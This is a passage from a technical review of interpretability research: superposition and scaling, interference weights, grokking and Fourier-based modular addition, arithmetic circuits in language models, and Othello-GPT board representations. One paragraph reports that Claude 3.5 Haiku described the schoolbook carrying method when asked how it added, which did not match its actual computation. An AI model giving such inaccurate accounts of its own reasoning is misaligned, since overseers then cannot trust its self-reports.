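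In 2022 the best evidence offered for the theory from real models was that polysemantic neurons are common, as the theory predicts. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, which weakens this evidence. For example, a network with two neurons can store two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although nothing is in superposition. A 2026 claim that researchers had misread polysemantic neurons would, if correct, weaken the evidence further. The theory needed a numerical prediction that researchers could test.

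### A prediction about model size

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how the toy model's loss depends on its width. As language models get larger, the reducible part of their loss falls as a power law, in proportion to 1 divided by the model's size raised to a fixed exponent. Several theories explain this, but most predict an exponent that depends on the details of the data.

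Networks can use superposition to different degrees. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model with equally important features, calls a representation partial when directions overlap but the network still drops some features. Liu and colleagues compared networks that represent little more than *m* features with networks that represent all of them. They controlled how many features the networks represented through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights towards zero. Ordinary weight decay made the networks drop features. Reversing it to push each feature's vector towards length 1 made them keep all the features.

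When the network drops features, almost all of its loss comes from those features. Widening the network by one dimension lets it represent roughly one more feature, so the improvement depends on how common that feature is. The loss therefore follows a power law only if the feature frequencies also follow one.

When the network represents every feature, its loss comes from interference between the feature vectors. If many more than *m* unit vectors share *m* dimensions, their average squared overlap cannot fall much below 1/*m*. Errors are proportional to squared overlaps, so doubling the width *m* should halve the loss whatever the feature frequencies are.

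The experiments used 10,240 features, widths from 8 to 1,024 and three very different frequency patterns. With all features represented, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, close to the predicted value of 1. When a few features were far more common than the rest, the rule broke down and the loss fell faster. One data-centre graphics card was enough for these runs.

Liu and colleagues then studied four families of language models (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as that feature's direction. Because the vocabulary is known, this avoids the problem of not having a list of features.

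The average squared overlap between tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, as predicted. But random directions would also give an average of 1/*m*, so this shows only that the directions are well spread out, not that training arranged them in any special way. Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to the data because the data were too noisy.

The loss measurements are more informative. The researchers fitted the loss on four collections of text as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^*a*, with the same exponent *a* for all the models. The fit includes the constant because even a perfect model cannot predict text with certainty, and its value could differ for each combination of model family and text. The best fit was *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. They also converted the published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, and obtained 0.88.

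These numbers are close to 1, and the theory could easily have failed this test. However, wider models in these families are also deeper, so the measurement cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues argue that width and depth should contribute similar amounts to the loss if designers balance them sensibly, but they do not know how the loss depends on depth. A theory that attributed most of the improvement to depth might fit equally well. Liu and colleagues also expect the rule to matter less above 70 billion parameters, where designers have mostly added layers.

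It is also unclear why language models represent all their tokens. Liu and colleagues had to reverse the weight decay to guarantee this in the toy model, which nobody does when training a language model. They suggest that the loss function for predicting tokens may have the same effect, but did not test this.

The idea of superposition therefore carries over fairly well to models several hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, at least for tokens at the output. The evidence has little bearing on the more abstract features in the middle layers, where researchers most want to apply the idea and have tried to recover features by dictionary learning. It also comes only from dense models. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because they can have many specialised neurons that are idle most of the time. Many of the largest open models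 of 2026 have this design, so the prediction matters more now than it did then.

### Interference in a trained transformer

If features overlap, the connections between them must overlap too. In the pentagon, every feature has a non-zero connection to every other, although the task requires none of these connections. A researcher who took the entries of *WᵀW* to describe the network's purpose would see 20 meaningless relationships. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for connections like these in a transformer trained on text.

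Their model has one layer, a residual stream 256 numbers wide, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters in total. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. Turner and colleagues left out layer normalisation so that they could multiply the matrices along any path through the model and get a fixed number, which they call a virtual weight, for the connection between the path's two ends. For example, the virtual weight from the token "IN" to the token "E" is how much "IN" directly raises the logit for "E".

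To deal with polysemantic neurons, they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the layer using 4,096 more interpretable features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits produced 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of original parameters. All of these weights pass through the same 256 dimensions, so the model cannot set each one independently.

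In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse. The connection also doesn't depend on the transcoder, so a bad choice of features can't explain it.

Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text. For a weight *w* from a token to a logit, the estimate at each place where the token occurs is:

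```
effectiveness = ½ × w² × q × (1 − q)
```

Here *q* is the probability that the model gives to the target token. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, nearly 18,000 times as much. "utions" can therefore have the largest weight and almost no effect, because other paths through the model make its probability very low.

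A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when researchers remove it. A negative score means that the model predicts better without the weight. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful, so helpfulness identifies them directly. But most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding the sign of the average takes a lot of text. They therefore measured helpfulness mainly on samples and used effectiveness, which is easier to compute, for all 331 million weights.

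The size of a virtual weight poorly predicted how helpful it was, and useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were very helpful.

Effectiveness was most informative at the extremes. The least effective weights hardly mattered, and the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful, with benefits at least ten times the harm done by any harmful weight in the sample. In between, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Interference is common in this model, but training seems to have limited the harm it does.

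Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a small set of connections that a person could read. The model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, which is close to the original number of parameters, made the model much worse.

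Better scores would probably not solve this, because nearly half of the sampled weights were slightly helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require about 2.4% of the weights, or some 8 million, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%. Turner and colleagues think the remedy is a better choice of features, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, so that one connection can replace thousands. Their transcoder was imperfect and some of its features were still polysemantic, which may account for part of the density. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

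This network learned from real text and shows the same interference as the toy model, but it is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the largest open models. The evidence from larger models is only suggestive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but did not measure its effect on the loss. Turner and colleagues say their two scores do not scale well to frontier models, except perhaps for connections that lead directly to the logits.

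## Modular addition, and whether large models add the same way

Researchers have a far better understanding of networks that learn modular addition than of Turner and colleagues' small language model. They can write the networks' main computation in four lines, and their explanation is detailed enough to compare with how language models add.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters. They trained the models to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

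Trained on half of the division table, the network got almost all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of it right.

The delay depended on how much of the table the network saw, and was small with plenty of data. When the task was combining permutations of five objects and the network saw 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Adding weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. Some operations were too irregular for the network to generalise. It never did so on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, even with 95% of the table.

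In their modulo-113 experiments, Nanda and colleagues gave the one-layer transformer two numbers and an equals sign, and read its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest. The network had memorised the training sums by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but generalised only after around epoch 10,000.

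### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle. Adding 5 then means moving five places, and moving past 112 leads back to 0, so the result is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A point on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and the network stores both for each number. It does this for several circles with different frequencies. On a circle with frequency *k*, consecutive numbers sit *k* places apart instead of one.

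For numbers *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the computation is:

```
store:    cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)      with w = 2πk/113
combine:  cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
          sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
score c:  cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
```

The embedding table stores the positions of *a* and *b*. The two middle lines are standard trigonometric identities that turn these into the position of their sum. The last line compares that position with every possible answer. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

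Adding 3 and 6 modulo 7 shows the steps with smaller numbers. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the point at 102.9 degrees. The number at that point is 2, which is correct because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

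| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Score with *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Each frequency gives its highest wrong scores to different answers, so the three scores add up to 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

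Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer always scores within 0.002 of it. The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6. The network also multiplies the scores by large constants, so the softmax gives its top answer a probability close to 1.

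The multiplication in the middle lines is hard for a transformer because the residual stream only adds. Attention heads can compute products because each head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight. In this network, the weight a head gives to *a* rather than *b* and the vector it copies both rise and fall as waves. Two of the four heads compute products this way, each at one frequency, while the other two mainly strengthen the stored sines and cosines. The neurons compute further products. Nanda and colleagues explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons using products and squares of the sines and cosines at one frequency.

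### Evidence that the network rotates

The Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, revealed the periodic structure. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, whereas a table of random numbers would have contained all 56. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

To test whether the network needs these waves, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting any other did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sine and cosine of each of the five frequencies to the output. This raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the loss of 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

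A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits. Four more networks with different random starting points passed the same tests, each using a different set of three or four frequencies. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found a similar result in networks that learned modular arithmetic in several artificial languages, where five Fourier components were both necessary and sufficient to preserve the solution.

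### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which key frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured the restricted loss, which is the loss with only the key frequencies kept in the logits, and the excluded loss, which is the loss on the training sums with only those frequencies removed. A network that relies on memorised answers should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, because those answers are spread over all the frequencies.

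Up to epoch 1,400, the network behaved as if it were memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose as the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the rotation circuit. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, which had been adding noise to the logits for unseen sums, and the test loss suddenly fell. The jump in accuracy therefore came well after the rotation circuit had started to work.

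*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. But the measures require a network that is already trained and fully understood. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and both measures apply only to this task.

Weight decay may also explain the switch from memorising to the rotation circuit. Memorising takes more weight for every extra sum, while one rotation circuit handles them all, so with enough data the circuit needs less weight. According to the same review, Varma and colleagues developed this explanation, used it to predict that a grokked network would go back to memorising ("ungrokking") if it continued training on too small a part of the table, and then confirmed the prediction. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to curves that researchers had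 already seen.

Weight decay cannot be the only cause, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation, but the network in Power and colleagues' most dramatic run grokked without weight decay, perhaps because training on small random batches has a similar effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Changing the size of the initial weights can do both. The delay therefore depends on the training setup and can occur outside arithmetic, but this does not mean that large language models normally learn this way.

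*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) places the start of the algorithm even earlier. It examined simpler networks without attention, including some that could not generalise because many of their training answers were wrong. Even in those networks, the wave on each neuron's output was shifted by the sum of the shifts of its two input waves, as the algorithm requires. Idealised networks built from these shifts reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That may be too strong, since the researchers supplied the clean waves and the rest of the idealised design. The original weights contained much of the information that the algorithm needs, but the original networks could not use it.

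### Rival algorithms in small networks

Rotation is not the only way to add on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called it the clock algorithm and described an alternative, the pizza, which averages the points for *a* and *b* instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint of the two points lies halfway between them in angle, so doubling its angle gives the position of the sum. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the points move apart, and the score shrinks with it:

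```
clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))
```

For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the extra factor is 0.22 at the first frequency, 0.90 at the second and 0.62 at the third. The right answer gets a total of 1.75, and the highest-scoring wrong answers get 0.22. The pizza algorithm still works as long as the other frequencies make up for the one at which the two numbers are nearly opposite.

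Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary attention learn the clock algorithm, while transformers that always attend equally to both numbers learn the pizza algorithm. This makes sense because fixed attention can average two vectors but cannot multiply them. It would also mean that a small design change is enough to change the algorithm, even when the task and accuracy stay the same.

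It is easy to mistake the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from the pizza formula and found that the clock's terms still explained 81% of their variation. A high percentage alone is therefore weak evidence for a clock, although the 95% that Nanda and colleagues obtained is probably too high for a pizza. A better test is whether the correct answer's logit depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, as it should only in a pizza. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.17 for a pizza and 0.85 for a clock on a scale that measures this. Every modulo-31 network in the 2026 experiments scored at least 0.976, so those networks look like clocks. Not everyone accepts that networks with different types of attention learn different algorithms, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) says only that each type is "claimed" to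 learn its algorithm.

The dispute is larger for tasks other than modular addition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them that meets certain conditions. Both the numbers modulo 113 and the 120 permutations of five objects form groups. A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. Chughtai and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm for all groups, in which the network turns *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer *c*.

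Their results support this much better for modular addition than for other groups. In eight runs on addition modulo 113 and 118, the predicted terms explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the logits. They explained 46 to 68% on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, and 59% in one run on permutations of five objects. The networks still solved all of these tasks almost perfectly, so the proposed algorithm leaves out much of what they do.

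In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied similar networks on permutations and concluded instead that the networks use subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, and do not multiply matrices. For example, the permutations of five objects that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup. Its cosets sort all 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where the fifth object ends up. If one permutation moves the fifth object to position 2 and the next moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, the combination moves the fifth object to position 4. A network can raise the logits of all 24 permutations that move the fifth object there. After enough checks of this kind, only one permutation fits them all.

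The first grokking paper contained a hint of cosets. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on permutations, the permutations fell into clusters, and each cluster was a coset of a ten-element subgroup.

The same measurements can fit both explanations. A function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a combination of a constant and a single representation, called the standard representation. A network that only checked cosets would therefore seem to concentrate on a few representations, as the matrix algorithm predicts. In the run with 59% of the logits explained, the key representations were the standard one and the sign, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd. Cosets could account for both. Telling the explanations apart requires testing the network's intermediate steps as well as showing which representations it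 uses.

The dispute over cosets does not affect the account of addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the numbers modulo 113 have no subgroups except zero alone and the whole set, so exact cosets are of no use. The clock algorithm also works for multiplication. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents, because every such number is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies this idea to a transformer that learns modular multiplication. For permutations, however, researchers still disagreed about the algorithm, even though the networks were small enough to study completely.

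### How language models add

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, such as 15 + 93 = 108, rather than modular addition. But representing numbers on circles could still be useful, because the last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10, which wraps around from 9 to 0.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, and it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They used the logit lens to read the model's provisional answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

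The model gets from the rough answer to the exact one by adding up waves. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. Attention layer 40 favours numbers with the right remainder after division by 5 or 10. Across the test set, the strongest short waves repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. Much longer waves favour numbers of roughly the right size. An even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8, and of the numbers ending in 8, 108 is the closest to the rough answer.

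Zhou and colleagues tested which layers use which waves by filtering some of them out. Removing the short waves from the MLP layers did no harm, and neither did removing the long waves from the attention layers. The MLP layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers supply the remainders.

This looks like the modular-addition network with an estimate added, but the useful waves were already in GPT-2 XL's number embeddings, learned from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the sums from scratch, it used only the long waves and was less accurate. When they gave the untrained network GPT-2 XL's number embeddings, it reached perfect test accuracy.

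Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar structure in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-J. They describe each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 6 and 36 have the same position on the circle that repeats every 10. The models kept much of their ability to add when the researchers reduced the activations to these few directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the clock algorithm on each circle and combine the results.

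Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a less tidy description of models of similar size, including Llama 3 8B. They found a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule and their combined output gives the correct answer. For example, one late neuron, which they classified as responding to results from 4 to 6, boosts the tokens "5", "05" and "005" the most.

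The two descriptions conflict less than the titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 fits both, since it follows a simple rule and its activity repeats every 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark described individual neurons as sums of waves cut off below a threshold. They disagree with Nikankin and colleagues mainly about whether these pieces count as one algorithm. Mapping a model's errors might help to decide, because a model built from separate rules should fail on the sums that its rules cover badly, while a faulty clock algorithm should spread its errors more regularly.

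### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that was not Anthropic's most capable even at release. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features in an interpretable stand-in for the model influence one another.

The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to give a sum near 92. The other uses their last digits, 6 and 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table to give a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which did not match the computation they had found inside it.

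The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. The journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the entry helps the model predict that year in a reference to the volume. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This kind of reuse does not occur in a network trained only on modular addition.

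One reason for caution is that Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their successes. Another is that their method looks for features that are usually inactive and have a clear meaning, so it could cut a smooth circle into ten pieces, one for each final digit, and make a clock look like an addition table. But waves do not explain everything in the model. Anthropic's researchers also found features for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and these do not repeat at regular intervals.

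### Periodic features without a common algorithm

The large models were doing a different task from the modulo-113 network, so size may not explain the difference between them. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. It processed the digits in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions. So a tiny network can also split a sum into parts and use more than one method.

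How the tokenizer splits numbers also affects what a network learns. If a token holds up to three digits, a model must write a long answer in pieces, and each piece is a sum modulo 1,000. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that networks trained from scratch on such sums develop circular representations. When the whole answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which one the network learns. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues saw no short waves in the model they trained from scratch, since each of its answers was a single token.

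*Convergent Evolution* also reports that language models in general represent numbers with periodic components. Whether a simple probe can read the numbers' remainders from these representations depends on the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser. The use of periodic components is the part of the small-network finding that carries over best, but the periods differ. The modulo-113 networks learned different frequencies from each random starting point. The language models use periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and GPT-2 XL had them before it was trained on the addition exercises.

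The fairest comparison would give a language model a modular task, such as counting months, which is addition modulo 12. A circle of 12 months would solve it in one rotation. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February, all in one pass through the network. The model represents these numbers with circular Fourier features and seems to use the same addition circuit for several other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) likewise reports that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts. So on this modular task, the larger model uses circular representations but not the small network's algorithm. This makes sense because it already has a general way of adding, which a network trained only on modular sums lacks.

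Periodic features can also help explain mistakes. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work by Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict a model's accuracy in arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer followed sine waves. In Wen and colleagues' account of additions with around ten digits, noise pushes a hidden carry across the boundary between two digits, making the answer off by one. Studying the modulo-113 network doesn't help explain that mistake, because its task has no carries.

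## Othello-GPT and evidence for internal world models

The modulo-113 network's input contains both of the numbers it has to add, but a network that predicts legal moves in Othello isn't given the current board. Its input lists the squares on which the players have placed discs, but not the discs' current colours, and whether a move is legal depends on those colours. The network might rely on correlations, such as the fact that corners are rarely playable early in a game. Or it might work out the board after each move and use it to find the next legal moves.

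*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had raised a similar question about chess, and its networks' predicted moves suggested that the networks tracked the pieces. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose the simpler game of Othello and looked for a representation of the board inside the network.

### The game and the two networks

Black and White play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, starting with two discs each in the centre. A player must place a disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may change colour many times.

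Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in its input shows that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 human championship games. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

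Memorising games cannot explain the network's low error rate. Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data and trained the network again, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, while their nonlinear probe was a small network with one hidden layer. Always predicting "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

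| Probe | Untrained network | Championship version | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

On an untrained network, whose activations also contain traces of the moves, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one. This suggests that the nonlinear probe was not computing the board itself from such traces, and Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

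### Why "black" and "white" defeat a linear probe

That conclusion was hard to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions in a network's activations and underlies many of the field's tools. According to Nanda, Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from simpler linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

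Olah was right. The network codes each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", as Nanda's weekend project had suggested. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested this more systematically.

Suppose the network stores two numbers. The first, *s*, is +1 if the disc on square D3 is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The second, *t*, is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.

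| Disc on D3 | Black to move (*t* = +1) | White to move (*t* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | *s* = +1 | *s* = −1 |
| White | *s* = −1 | *s* = +1 |

A linear probe for "black" computes *as* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for a black disc and negative for a white one. The two black cases give *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The two white cases, *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative, and no choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. The colour depends on the product of *s* and *t*, which a small nonlinear probe can compute.

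This also explains the linear probes' scores. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the remaining 47% of squares, an error rate of about 23.5%. The linear probes on the trained networks had error rates close to that.

Linear probes that classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy on the synthetic version. These labels suit the game because both colours follow the same rules, so the network can use one set of rules for both players. Some of its attention heads attend only to every other move, which would help the network separate the two players' moves. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for each square that shows whether the latest move flipped its disc.

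### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, both groups changed the represented board and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it. The test of Li and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the network on part of a game and pick a square, for example one with a white disc.
2. Adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe reports a black disc there. Repeat this in each later layer, because otherwise those layers still receive information about the old board.
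3. Work out the legal moves on the edited board. If there are, say, eight, compare them with the network's top eight predictions and count both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

Without editing, the old predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the new board. Editing reduced this to 0.12. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for including an illegal move and one for missing a legal move, so at least 94% of the cases had no errors. The edits worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, averaging 0.06 errors. The network cannot have learned the right moves for those boards from examples of them in training.

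Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with a single addition in each layer. To turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc, they added the "mine" direction for that square. This left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc with the "empty" direction left 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also got nearly perfect results from simple edits. A simpler edit is less likely to work by pushing the network into an abnormal state that happens to give the right moves.

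However, the network does not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about move 30, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough, such as whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. Editing the internal board still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several circuits, or makes a quick first guess and refines it with the board.

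### A list of local rules

These experiments don't show how the network computes the state of the board. The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, written by trainees whom Nanda mentored in the summer of 2024, describes the computation as many rules, each covering a small part of the board.

Roughly, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is often right, because the move may have flipped those discs, but it also wrongly applies when B4 or C4 is still "mine". In those cases the network takes more layers to reach the correct board.

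The second half of the network has neurons that respond to patterns on the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a line of opposing discs from G1 to one of the player's own. The trainees found 610 neurons that fire almost exactly when one of a small group of such patterns is present. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75% of all the patterns this accurately, and 91% under a looser standard. Deleting one of these neurons usually changed the probability of its move by only a percent or two, so the network does not depend much on any single one. In the last layer, the pattern neurons mostly make their moves less likely. The trainees suspect that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in training.

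This is compatible with a world model, because some of the rules produce the network's representation of the board, and the editing experiments work however that representation is produced. The report challenges the idea that the network learned one short algorithm for Othello, though the trainees say they can't rule out such an algorithm alongside the rules.

A short step-by-step algorithm may not fit in the network, which has eight layers. Which discs a move flips depends on which discs earlier moves flipped, so the obvious method replays the game one move at a time, for up to 60 moves. Commenters on the report pointed out that a fast parallel calculation often looks like many separate checks, even when one simple description generates all of them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, describes the flipping rules in such a general form, as a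 certain number of "mine" discs followed by a "yours" disc in a given direction. The network may still have learned each case separately.

The trainees worried that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task and has room for thousands of special rules that a language model would not have the capacity for. However, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which linear board representations appeared even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and became stronger with depth.

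### Two games that reach the same board

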